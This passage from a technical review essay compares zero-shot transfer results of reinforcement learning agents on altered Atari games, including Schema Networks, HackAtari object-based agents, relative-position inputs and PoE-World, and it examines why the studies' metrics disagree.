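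The juggling score of −0.1 is nearly perfect, since the best possible score in that variant is zero, according to Vicarious' notes to the released games, *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*. If the agent loses one point for each missed ball, it missed about one ball in every nine games.

The result for negative bricks is the least certain. Schema Networks lead the better A3C version by 4.2 points, which is less than either standard deviation. A lead that small could still be reliable if it were averaged over many games, but the researchers don't report how many they ran.

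The spread also matters for interpreting the famous moved-paddle score, 0.6 ± 20.1. An agent that never returned the ball would score about the same in every game, but a spread of 20 points means that some games went well and others very badly. An agent that scored 20.7 in half its games and −19.5 in the other half, for example, would have this average and spread. Because the average covers only two training runs, one of the two agents may even have coped with the higher paddle while the other didn't.

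### The test with Progressive Networks

Kansky and colleagues also compared their agent with Progressive Networks, a method designed for transfer. This method trains an A3C network on one task, freezes the trained network, and adds a new A3C network for the next task. Connections between the two let the new network reuse the frozen network's features.

Both methods trained on 100,000 frames of the standard game and then on 45,000 frames of the middle-wall variant. The Progressive Network needed considerable time to learn the variant. The Schema Network played it well from the start and did not improve, because the wall follows rules it had already learned.

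This test fairly illustrates how the two methods differ, but it provides little evidence of how well Progressive Networks transfer. They can only pass on what the first network has learned, and that network trained for 100,000 frames, a two-thousandth of the 200 million usual for Atari. The company's Breakout is probably easier to learn than the original, but a test that started from a fully trained network would still be much more informative.

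### Training budgets and the choice of runs

The scores for Schema Networks average all five training runs, while those for A3C average only the best two of five. This favours A3C, which did not learn reliably in every run. A3C also had twice as many frames and trained on the full-sized game. However, two runs reveal very little about how much A3C agents differ from one another.

A more serious gap is that Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the standard game. A3C trained on that game, so they left the score out because it would not measure zero-shot transfer. But without it, nobody can calculate a retained score. Vicarious says the same agent reached expert scores but doesn't give a number.

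The company did publish scores on both the normal and altered games for its own version of Space Invaders, where the result is much less dramatic and A3C did not fail on every small change. A3C scored 44.2 out of a possible 50 on the normal game and 34.5 when the shields were 3% higher. With random play counted as zero, it kept about 82% of its score. Schema Networks fell from 46.5 to 45.4. In a version with a single alien, A3C scored 6.9, slightly less than the 7.5 of random play, while Schema Networks scored 9.7.

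*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) helps show whether A3C failed in Breakout only because it had trained too little. Its A3C agent trained on Atari Breakout for 43 million frames, over 200 times as many as the agent in the Schema Networks experiments, and scored 302. When Gamrian and Goldberg changed only the picture, for example by adding a rectangle or some green lines to the background, the agent scored between 0 and 3 on all four variants. More training therefore doesn't make A3C robust in general.

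Gamrian and Goldberg also trained a separate network to translate the altered screens back into the original game's style. On the translated screens, the same A3C agent scored between 300 and 362 without further training. The agent had kept its ability to play but could not use it on unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar image explains only part of the moved-paddle result, because a higher paddle also meets the ball earlier, which changes the timing.

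### How much the built-in assumptions contribute

An obvious objection to the comparison is that Schema Networks started with much of the solution built in. Its input was already divided into labelled objects. Its design also assumes that only nearby things affect an entity and that the same rules apply everywhere on the screen. Both assumptions are true of Breakout, and together they nearly guarantee success when the paddle is moved higher.

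Kansky and colleagues anticipated the point about labels by adding 34 image channels to the input of one version of A3C, four for the shape each pixel belongs to and 30 for the parts of the paddle. This version did better with the offset paddle, juggling and negative bricks, but no better with the middle wall or random target. It stayed well behind Schema Networks in the first four variants, so labels alone evidently don't account for the gap.

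Schema Networks' other assumptions could explain their advantage over A3C. Even with labels, A3C had no built-in rule that objects behave the same way everywhere, and no planner. A better control would be an ordinary neural network that learns to predict the next screen from the same labels and small neighbourhoods, combined with the same planner. If it did as well as a Schema Network, locality and planning would explain the success, and the logical rules would matter less.

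Vicarious' researchers answer that the aim is to build in good assumptions, and that learning from raw pixels is an advantage only if it leads to knowledge that generalises. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) argue that no algorithm can learn every kind of problem efficiently, so any efficient learner relies on assumptions about its problems. They see the task as finding assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to be widely useful, as those of the human brain seem to be. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, also defend giving an agent human-like prior knowledge, and say they do not intend deep reinforcement learning as a baseline for their own agent.

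I find this convincing as a case for building agents differently. But it means the Breakout scores compare two designs, and show that an agent with suitable assumptions transfers better than one without them. We can't tell from these scores how much of the game's structure A3C could have learned from more varied training.

The variants also suit the Schema Network's assumptions, because they all keep the game's rules and change only the layout. If pressing "left" moved the paddle right, the learned paddle rule would be false, and the network would keep planning with it until it learned a new one. Kansky and colleagues list other limits: their games are deterministic, all quantities are reduced to yes-or-no variables, and the agent is always given the exact position of every object.

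### Delta Schema Networks and a second ball

A separate group rebuilt the method three years later. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had their network predict only what changes between one frame and the next:

next state = current state − what disappears + what appears

When the ball moves from column 10 to column 11, one rule removes it from column 10 and another creates it in column 11. Bricks that stay in place need no rule. As before, the agent receives the object type of every pixel, here for the last two frames.

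After training on normal Breakout, the agent played a version with two balls and got a similar average score without further training. The result comes from five runs and supports the idea that local rules transfer, since the second ball obeys the same rules as the first. The test is narrow, though, and the researchers didn't try any other agent on the two-ball version. They trained a DQN agent once, on the normal game, and it needed many more steps to reach the same level.

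In the normal game, the agent sometimes left bricks standing after it had opened a gap to the top wall. Its rules still described the game correctly, but the next reward was then too far in the future for the planner to find.

Gorodetskiy and colleagues also report that some learned rules included an action that had no effect on the outcome but had coincided with it in the training data, which raises a problem for the claim that schemas capture causes. They modified the planner to work around such rules. A rule that a person can read may therefore still be a shortcut, much like the use of the opponent's paddle in Pong.

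### The moved paddle in arguments about deep learning

The example became widely known through *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a critique of the field by the psychologist Gary Marcus. A popular video had described DQN as realising that digging a tunnel is the best way to win at Breakout. Marcus replied that the system had learned no such thing, and cited A3C's failures with the moved paddle and the middle wall. He argued that these failures make it misleading to credit deep reinforcement learning with concepts such as "wall" or "paddle". In a footnote, he conceded that Schema Networks apparently lack the generality of DeepMind's system, which learned many games.

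Marcus was right that a high score doesn't show that an agent has a concept, but the evidence was weak for such a broad conclusion. It came from A3C agents that Vicarious had trained for 200,000 frames on its own version of the game, while the tunnelling claim was about a different algorithm with far more training. The later Toybox experiments used PPO, but they tested tunnelling directly and are better evidence for this part of Marcus's argument.

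Others repeated the claim in broader terms. The blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018) summarises Marcus as holding that "if a task is perturbed even in minor ways, deep learning breaks". George and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such networks struggle when a game is "even slightly altered". Neither version allows for exceptions, but there are some even within Breakout, such as the Toybox agent that could handle unfamiliar launch angles.

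## Agents that are given objects instead of pixels

In Vicarious' Breakout experiments, object labels helped A3C on some variants, but it still performed much worse than Schema Networks. Other researchers have replaced the picture with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. An agent with a correct list can't mistake a recolored car for something unfamiliar, so poor vision doesn't explain any failures when the game changes.

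### Reading objects from the console's memory

Most of these lists come from software that *OCAtari* (2023) introduced. The software finds objects either by searching the screen for their known colours or by reading the console's 128 bytes of working memory, the same bytes that memory edits overwrite.

Each game needs its own set of formulas for reading the memory. Suppose the byte for the ball's horizontal position in Pong contains 130, and the game draws the ball 49 pixels to the left of that column. The formula subtracts 49 and lists a ball at column 81. If the ball was at column 79 one step earlier, its horizontal velocity is 2.

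The object list includes things like paddles, cars and enemies but leaves out anything treated as background, which in Ms. Pac-Man includes the maze. An agent that plays from the list never receives the positions of the walls, so it has to learn by trial and error where it can go.

### Colour changes and rule changes

The 2025 HackAtari study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, included several object-based agents, all trained with PPO. Some received "planes", a separate black-and-white picture for each kind of object with a white box wherever one stands. Others received the object list itself. The study also included SCoBots, the agents with readable decisions that first exposed the shortcut in Pong. Each cell below gives the score on the default game and then on the variant:

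| Variant | Pixels | Planes | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Pong, motionless opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Frostbite, repositioned ice | 301 → 9 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
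| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

Object input eliminates the failures in the first two rows. This was inevitable because none of these three inputs contains colour, but it confirms that the pixel agent's collapse in performance in those games came from the image, since nothing else changed.

In Freeway, the object list gives the agent every car's exact position and shows that none is moving, yet the agent never gets across the road. It had only encountered moving cars, so a list full of zero velocities was as unfamiliar to it as a strange picture would be to a pixel agent. In Pong, the same kind of agent loses to the motionless opponent by almost the largest possible margin. Evidently, an object list makes it as easy for the agent to rely on the opponent's position as on the ball's.

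SCoBots cope much better with both changes. They probably succeed in Pong because of the earlier repair, which removed the opponent from the list. In Freeway, they even score higher than in the default game, as a person would.

On average, SCoBots lost 0.2 on the human-normalised scale, while agents given the object list or planes lost 0.6 and pixel agents lost 1.2. The 0.2 is 20 percentage points of human-level performance, not 20% of the agents' own score. SCoBots also had less to lose. In Breakout, the pixel agent's default score of 391 is about 13.5 on that scale, while SCoBots' 21 is about 0.7, so they could have lost only 0.7 even if they had failed completely.

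The results for individual games are less favorable. Among the 15 variants that people also played, SCoBots lost more than four-fifths of their score in Bank Heist, Bowling, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In Kangaroo, they scored zero both before and after the change. Seaquest is a weak example because the edit removes the enemies that supply most of the points, but a loss of available points can't explain all four of the other drops.

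Differences in training also complicate the comparison. The agents with planes trained for 40 million frames, while the pixel agents trained for 200 million. The shorter training may explain why the agents with planes start from a lower score in River Raid, and it may also have left them less specialised in the default game.

### Marking the objects in the picture

Planes keep the layout of the screen, so an ordinary convolutional network can process them. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took an early, related approach, adding object masks to a Rainbow agent in Frostbite and examining how it responded to unfamiliar situations.

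In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) systematically tested such inputs, which they call "object channels". Pong would have one channel for the agent's paddle, one for the opponent's and one for the ball. Each channel is a grid of zeros with ones where the object is. With four frames, the network receives 12 grids instead of four greyscale pictures. They found that the channels substantially improved zero-shot scores under controlled changes to the games, with little or no loss of performance on the default versions.

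The same six researchers had published detailed scores a year earlier. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared planes with three simpler masks:

- **Object masks** black out the background and leave the objects as they are.
- **Binary masks** replace every object with a white box.
- **Class masks** give each kind of object its own shade.

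All of these agents won default Pong by 21 points to none. Against the motionless opponent, their scores were:

| Input | Motionless opponent |
|---|---|
| Pixels | −4 |
| Object masks | 20 |
| Binary masks | 11 |
| Class masks | 8 |
| Planes | 12 |
| Object list | −21 |

The most symbolic input scored worst, and every mask scored better than the full picture. This is good evidence against Delfosse and colleagues' earlier argument that an agent needs a symbolic description of the game to avoid this shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks steer the agent towards objects, while the convolutional network favours things that are close together. Unlike the opponent, the ball touches the agent's paddle, so the two biases together would favour the ball as a cue.

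This explanation does not easily account for the best score in the table, which came from object masks in Pong. Pong's background is a single colour apart from the borders and the score display, so an object mask hardly changes the picture. It is hard to see how such a small change could turn a narrow defeat into a near-perfect win by directing attention to objects. Chance differences between training runs may be part of the answer, since each result rests on only three runs. In the HackAtari study, the order was different, with planes scoring 17 and object masks 12. It seems fairly certain that masks help in Pong, but it is less clear which mask helps most.

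Elsewhere, the benefit mostly disappeared once the rules changed. The masked agents kept their scores when objects changed colour, but did much worse when the cars in Freeway behaved differently.

Masks can also remove information the agent will need later. On default Ms. Pac-Man, agents that could not see the maze scored between 4,549 and 7,188, while the pixel agent scored 3,174. The maze looked the same in every game, so an agent could memorize the corridors. But in River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river, and the masks hide the banks. In a variant that straightens the river, the pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the scores of all four masked agents fell from about 8,000 to below 3,000.

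One way around this problem is to give the network both objects and pixels. In the 2026 study, adding object channels to the ordinary picture improved robustness and sample efficiency compared with pixels alone. The combined agent still receives the riverbanks, but it also receives colours and any other misleading cues in the picture.

### Positions relative to the player

SCoBots use relations between objects, whereas the ordinary object list gives only absolute positions, measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by making every position in the list relative to one reference object, usually the player.

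For an object with position p and velocity v, the transformation is

relative position = p − p_player

relative velocity = v − v_player

Their example comes from Asterix, in which the player collects useful objects such as cauldrons and avoids lyres:

| Scene | Asterix | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper platform | row 1, column 0 | row 1, column 5 | 0 rows, 5 columns |
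| Lower platform | row 3, column 4 | row 3, column 9 | 0 rows, 5 columns |

The right move is the same in both scenes, but a network given absolute positions receives different numbers in each and has to learn the move twice. Relative positions avoid this because they are the same in both scenes. Velocities can be made relative too. If Asterix moves right by one column per step and the cauldron moves right by three, the cauldron's relative velocity is two columns per step.

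The same subtraction protects the agent when the whole scene moves. If everything shifts by an amount b, then

(p + b) − (p_player + b) = p − p_player

The shift cancels out, and it also cancels out of the velocities, because each velocity is the difference between two positions that have shifted equally. The network therefore receives the same input and gives each action the same probability. This holds for any network and requires no training.

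### Losses on shifted screens and altered games

The researchers trained agents on 13 default games for 40 million frames, with five runs per game. They used two kinds of network. The simple one has a fixed slot for each object, and the other is a transformer, which compares all the objects with one another and accepts any number of them in any order. They tested each network with absolute and relative positions, and trained a pixel agent for comparison.

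To shift a screen, they trimmed part of its empty border so that the whole game moved without losing any content. The object-based agents had the same offset added to their coordinates. Another test changed only the order of the objects in the list. For the altered games, the researchers chose one HackAtari variant for each of ten games. The losses are 100% minus the interquartile mean of the retained scores, with the lowest possible score as the floor:

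| Agent | Shifted screen | Reordered list | Altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | – | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |

The pixel agent's 88% loss is striking because a person might not notice the shift. In Breakout, its score fell from 205 to 9. The small losses with relative positions are expected, since the shift mathematically cannot change that input. These figures are therefore useful only for checking that the software works and seeing how much scores vary by chance.

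Reordering the list of objects reveals a weakness that pixel-based agents don't have. The simple network learns what to expect in each slot, so it fails when a car moves from the third slot to the fifth, even though nothing in the game has changed. Giving the network relative positions doesn't help with this, but using the transformer does.

No such guarantee covers the altered games, whose results are in the last column. Both object-based agents lost much more performance than the pixel agent when given absolute positions, but only about as much when given relative positions. The pixel agent lost far less than pixel agents had in earlier studies, partly because this test used different variants. How an object list describes positions can therefore matter more for robustness to changed games than whether the agent has a list at all.

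Much of the contrast between the absolute and relative agents comes from Freeway and Pong. In a version of Freeway with stopped cars, the absolute agents' scores fell from 31 to 8 and 0, while the relative agents stayed at 32. When the opponent in Pong was hidden, the absolute agents' scores fell from 18 to about −20, while the relative agents kept their scores of 13 and 18.

The algebra doesn't explain the Pong result, because hiding the opponent doesn't shift the whole scene. Using relative positions doesn't remove the shortcut either, because an agent could still follow the opponent by keeping the vertical distance between the two paddles at zero, as it could with the ball. Keeping the opponent motionless would again be a stricter test than hiding it.

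Relative positions also improved play on the default games. The transformer's human-normalised score rose from 0.54 to 1.10 and the simple network's from 0.62 to 0.77, while the pixel agent scored 0.69. Much of the transformer's larger gain comes from a few games, such as Asterix, where its average rose from about 11,000 to 214,000 points.

### Changes that relative positions can't absorb

Every agent that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man scored far lower when the maze was changed. The transformer given object positions relative to the player fell from 2,449 to 214, and the pixel agent fell from 3,907 to 466. The object list doesn't include walls, so relative positions can't help an agent locate the new ones.

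This collapse hardly affects the 4% in the table because the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of results, and with ten games, nearly all the Ms. Pac-Man results fall there. A plain average over the ten games, calculated from the published scores, gives a loss of about 12% for the relative transformer and 18% for the pixel agent. The relative transformer still loses less, but relative positions look less like a full solution.

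The guarantee also fails when only some objects move. Shifting only the shields in Space Invaders changes their distance from the cannon, so the agent receives new numbers. The numbers also change when traffic speeds up or a wall appears in the middle of Breakout. An agent may cope with such changes, but it has to rely on what it learned in training.

Discarding the player's own position can also hurt performance. The transformer scored 13 on default Pong with relative positions and 18 with absolute ones, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the missing position made the game harder. In many games, the network can work out where the player is from objects that never move.

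The researchers choose the reference object by hand for each game, and the choice matters a great deal. They tested it in Tag, a simple game of their own in which the agent chases a target among five distracting objects. These are the transformer's catches in 500 steps:

| Reference object | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute positions) | 1.8 |

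Positions measured from a landmark are as unaffected by a shift of the whole scene as positions measured from the player, but an agent given landmark-based positions barely catches anything. The improvement in play must therefore come from measuring positions from an object that matters for the decision. Someone who understands the game has to choose that object. In a table-football simulation, for example, the researchers chose the ball, because the agent controls eleven figures and none of them is the obvious centre.

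They also assume that the object list is always correct. Reading the console's memory gives a nearly correct list in a well-understood game, but a camera or a learned detector would miss some objects and confuse some with others. Neither the table above nor the Atari results show how quickly the advantage would shrink as these errors became more common.

### Models of the game written as programs

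All the agents so far in this section learn which action to take in response to the objects. A Schema Network instead learns rules for what the objects will do and uses those rules to plan. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, with rules written as short Python programs, and tested their agent on altered versions of two Atari games.

A language model writes the programs after reading records of a demonstration lasting less than 1,000 frames. Each program covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies", and is silent about everything else. The system then combines their predictions:

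P(next value) ∝ P₁(next value)^θ₁ × P₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

Each P is one program's prediction of a property such as an object's velocity, and each θ is a weight. The system adjusts the weights to fit the combined prediction to the observed play as closely as possible, then deletes programs with very low weights.

Suppose a player who presses "left" is standing against a wall. Three velocities are possible:

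| Velocity | "Left" program, weight 1 | "Wall" program, weight 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |

The value in the first row of the last column is 0.90 × 0.05², divided by the total for all three rows. The wall program's prediction prevails because its weight is higher. Away from the wall, its condition doesn't apply, so it gives every velocity the same probability and the "left" program alone determines the prediction. This makes it possible to add a rule without rewriting the others. The agent plans by using the combined model to predict the results of different sequences of actions.

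Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave demonstrations only for the ordinary games. Pong-Alt has three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring underground rooms, has more enemies and ladders and a new layout. An agent scores there only if it reaches the key. PPO trained separately on each version:

| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
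|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planning | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Montezuma's Revenge result is more impressive. PoE-World reached the key in both versions, although the demonstration never did. PPO failed even after 20 million steps. Rules about ladders and skulls apply wherever those objects are, so in a new layout the agent has to make a new plan but learn few new rules.

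In Pong, the agent kept about three-quarters of its margin over random play when it faced the extra balls and opponents. But that margin was already small, since a score of −12.3 means losing by roughly 21 points to 9. The test is therefore better evidence of learning from little data than of robust skill. PPO, trained for 20 million steps, was much better at both versions.

These scores aren't a direct comparison of how well the two methods transfer, because PPO learned each altered game from scratch. Training PPO on ordinary Pong and then testing it on Pong-Alt would provide that comparison. The PoE-World scores also weren't strictly zero-shot, since the agent could interact with the game for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation and use them to correct its model.

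The language model may also have learned something about both games in training. A language model that chose the actions directly did about as badly as random play, so that knowledge wasn't enough to play the games, but it could still have helped with writing the rules. A newly invented game would be a better test of how much the system learns from the demonstration.

PoE-World needs a reliable object list as much as the other agents do. OCAtari missed objects often enough that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, so they tested only two games.

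## Where the experiments agree and why some disagree

The table lists the main zero-shot tests of agents that learn from pixels. The medians come from the published scores.

| Study | Agent | Change | Score used | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farebrother and colleagues | DQN | Nine switch settings in four games | Share of from-scratch baseline | 73% below baseline (median) |
| Rusu and colleagues | Rainbow-IQN | 69 switch settings in three games | Share of from-scratch baseline | 87% below baseline (median) |
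| Kansky and colleagues | A3C | Higher paddle in a rebuilt Breakout | Points | Unknown, as no default score is available |
| Gamrian and Goldberg | A3C | New background shapes in Breakout | Points | At least 99% |
| Witty and colleagues | Improved DQN | One filled segment in Amidar | Total reward | About 90% |
| Tosch and colleagues | PPO | 72 launch angles in Breakout | Best of 30 tries | Wall cleared at every playable angle |
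| Blüml and colleagues | PPO | 15 memory edits, one per game | Retained score above random play | 98% (median) |
| Derstroff and colleagues | PPO | Ten memory edits, one per game | Retained score above lowest possible score | 7% (interquartile mean) |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing, so the last column is not a ranking. The studies agree that the outcome depends heavily on how the game is altered. In the 2025 study, for example, PPO scored 413 in Breakout with red bricks but 4 with a red paddle and ball.

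### Poor generalisation in 2018, surprising transfer in 2022

Farebrother and colleagues concluded that DQN generalises poorly, while Rusu and colleagues reported a "surprising amount" of transfer. Yet the newer agent did not transfer better. Its median share of the baseline was 13%, compared with 27% for DQN (leaving out Freeway m1d1, where DQN's baseline is zero). The two studies have six other variants in common:

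| Variant | DQN, share of baseline | Rainbow-IQN, share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 4% | 1% |
| Freeway m4d0 | 53% | 55% |
| Breakout m12d0 | 64% | 9% |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 34% | 26% |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 20% | 11% |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 35% | 17% |

Stronger baselines explain some of the differences between the two studies. In Space Invaders m1d0, Rainbow-IQN scored 427 points to DQN's 259, but the Rainbow-IQN specialist scored 1,656 to the DQN specialist's 754. Both studies used sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, so those settings don't explain the differences.

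In Breakout m12d0, where the wall is invisible, Rainbow-IQN scored only 22 points, about half of DQN's 43, although it did far better than DQN on the default game (265 to 73). Rainbow-IQN had trained four times as long and may have specialised more in the default game, but the differences in algorithm and tuning could also explain the result.

The choice of variants made transfer look better in 2022 than in 2018. Breakout accounted for 23 of the 69 variants in 2022 but only one of nine in 2018. Rainbow-IQN reached at least half of the specialist's score on 22 variants, and 19 of those were in Breakout. The only Breakout variant in the 2018 experiment was the invisible wall, on which Rainbow-IQN reached a smaller share of the specialist's score in 2022 than on any other Breakout variant.

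The rest of the disagreement is about expectations. Farebrother and colleagues described the from-scratch score as a theoretical upper bound and thought a robust policy might carry over to slightly different games. Rusu and colleagues stressed that nothing guarantees a network's output on unfamiliar screens, so any sizeable score is notable. They also found that the default-trained agents did worse than the specialists on most variants, so the two studies largely agree on the facts.

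### PPO losses of 98% and 7%

The 2025 and 2026 HackAtari tests differ in their variants, training length, floor and averaging. Four variants appear in both studies, which makes it possible to separate some of these differences. Each cell gives PPO's score on the default game and then on the variant:

| Variant | 2025, 200 million frames | 2026, 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar, pig enemies | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
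| Boxing, switched positions | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite, repositioned ice | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The agents behave alike in three of the four games. Only Boxing fits the idea that longer training makes an agent more brittle, and one game is not enough to establish that. Testing copies of one agent saved throughout its training, as in the 2018 Freeway experiment, would check this directly.

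The interquartile mean hides the collapses in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man in 2026, while a plain average gives a loss of 18%.

The floor matters most in games like Boxing. When the 2025 PPO agent's boxer turned red, its score fell from 99 to −1, which is a loss of 102% with the 2025 floor but 50% with the 2026 one. The floor and the averaging together can't explain the gap between the studies, because scoring the 15 variants from 2025 by the 2026 method still gives a loss of about 80%.

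The experiments therefore disagree mainly because they used different variants. Blüml and colleagues picked their 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, and two of the 15 recolour objects that the player controls. The ten variants from 2026 include no simple recolourings, but they do include milder versions of some edits, such as moving the kangaroo's starting place instead of removing every enemy.

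Even variants that sound the same can give opposite results. The 2025 study stopped all the cars in Freeway in two ways, one of which, by its name, leaves them at the edge of the screen:

| Agent | Default | Cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

Testing only the first version would suggest that IMPALA copes with stopped cars and the other agents do not, while testing only the second would suggest the reverse. In 2026, PPO scored 32 in a third version, the same as on the default game.

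Two studies disagree about Pong with an invisible opponent, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in 2024 that pixel-based PPO agents dropped to about the level of random play. Derstroff and colleagues found in 2026 that theirs still scored 17. The 2026 edit clearly affected some agents, because those given absolute object positions fell to about −20. Running the 2024 agents on the 2026 edit would show whether the agents or the edits explain the difference.

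### New launch angles and one filled segment

PPO agents in Breakout could handle launch angles they had not seen in training, whereas a DQN agent in Amidar lost about 90% of its reward after researchers filled in one line segment. Training had prepared the Breakout agents much better for the new launch angles, even though that looks like the bigger change.

Ordinary play in Breakout already sends the ball in many directions, whereas training games in Amidar all begin nearly the same way. The Amidar agent had often seen filled segments, but never with the player and enemies in their starting positions.

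The benefits of more varied training support this explanation. Random actions at the start of training helped the Amidar agent on altered boards, and Space Invaders agents transferred better from moving shields to fixed ones than the other way round. The Space Invaders comparison is especially useful because the algorithm and the game are the same in both directions.

The two tests also used agents trained with different algorithms and measured success differently. The Breakout test required one success in 30 tries, while the Amidar test averaged the reward. A fairer comparison would train PPO on both games and compare average scores. If the explanation is right, starting Breakout with one brick missing should hardly lower the agent's score, because bricks disappear throughout training.

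### Which kinds of change hurt most

The 2025 scores allow a rough ranking. For each variant below, the retained score is the median over the five or six agents tested, with random play as the floor and negative values counted as zero. The last column gives the middle variant of each kind:

| Kind of change | Variants | Range of retained scores | Middle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 1 | 0% | 0% |
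| Colour | 5 | 0–87% | 3% |
| Position or layout | 7 | 0–91% | 10% |
| Speed | 3 | 0–69% | 67% |
| Opponent behaviour | 3 | 14–214% | 105% |

The table leaves out variants that lack a random-play score, remove a main source of points or don't clearly fit one kind of change. Sorting the variants is partly a matter of judgement, since a stopped enemy could count as a change of speed or of behaviour. The ranges overlap so much that the kind of change doesn't predict well how much a particular variant hurts an agent's performance.

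**New objects** rank first on very little evidence. The only case is Bank Heist, where two police cars that constantly chase the player reduced every agent's score to zero. The switch experiments support this ranking. In Freeway, Rainbow-IQN kept 1% of its default score when traffic was denser and 55% when vehicles changed speed at random.

**Colour** changes have uneven effects. In Boxing, every agent fell to about the level of random play when its own boxer turned red, and five of six lost at least 95% of their performance in Breakout with a red paddle and ball. Making all the bricks red or all the cars black usually did much less harm. Changing the appearance of what the agent controls may therefore do more harm than changing its surroundings. There are exceptions, such as the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues, which failed when the bricks changed colour.

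The effect of moving objects depends on how far they move. When the shields in Space Invaders moved by one pixel, the median agent kept 91% of its score. When they moved by three, it kept 30%, and all five agents did worse than with the one-pixel shift. In other games, a new maze or rearranged ice hurt scores even more.

Speed ranks lower partly because all three speed variants come from Freeway. In Space Invaders, Rainbow-IQN scored only 12% of its default points when the bombs were faster, so speed can matter as much as colour or position.

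**Opponent behaviour** ranks last because the motionless Pong opponent is not typical of the group. In the shooting game Star Gunner, four of six agents scored more when the flying enemies stayed still. DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Agents can therefore benefit from an easier game without further training.

**Scoring rules** can't be ranked this way, because changing them also changes what a point means. In one variant of Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, which accounts for the 7,064% gain on the study's poster. But random play also scored about nine times as much as in the original game, and people scored 15 times as much. Much of IMPALA's gain may come from more generous scoring.

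### Two verdicts on the same agent

The choice between the retained score and the share of baseline can reverse a conclusion even when everyone accepts the raw scores. These are the results of the default-trained Rainbow-IQN agent in Breakout, where random play scores so little that the floor hardly matters:

| Variant | Score | Retained score | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable ball | 212 | 80% | 51% |
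| Narrow paddle | 86 | 33% | 55% |
| Breakthru | 317 | 120% | 82% |
| Timed Breakout | 117 | 44% | 163% |

The agent does far better with the steerable ball than with the narrow paddle by retained score, but slightly worse by share of baseline. The two measures disagree because the specialist for the steerable ball scored 420, well above the 265 on default Breakout, while the specialist for the narrow paddle scored only 156. With the steerable ball, the agent kept most of its old score but missed the extra points that steering made possible. With the narrow paddle, it lost most of its score, but much of that loss came from the game being harder, so it still reached over half of the specialist's score.

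Breakthru and Timed Breakout show an even larger reversal. In Breakthru, the agent beat its default score but fell short of the specialist. In Timed Breakout, it scored less than half its default score but still beat the specialist. The Timed Breakout figures deserve less weight because that specialist was weak.

Publishing the raw scores of the agent, a specialist and random play on both versions would let readers calculate either ratio.

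## Does failure on an altered game show missing understanding, or is the test unfair?

A falling score shows that an agent played worse, but inferring what the agent understood takes several more steps, each of which is open to dispute.

### The inference step by step

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An agent scores well on the default game.
2. Its score drops sharply on a variant when it has no further training.
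3. Playing the variant well takes no skill beyond those that the default game takes.
4. An agent that understood the default game would have those skills and would use them in the variant.
5. So the agent did not understand the default game and must have earned its score in some other way.

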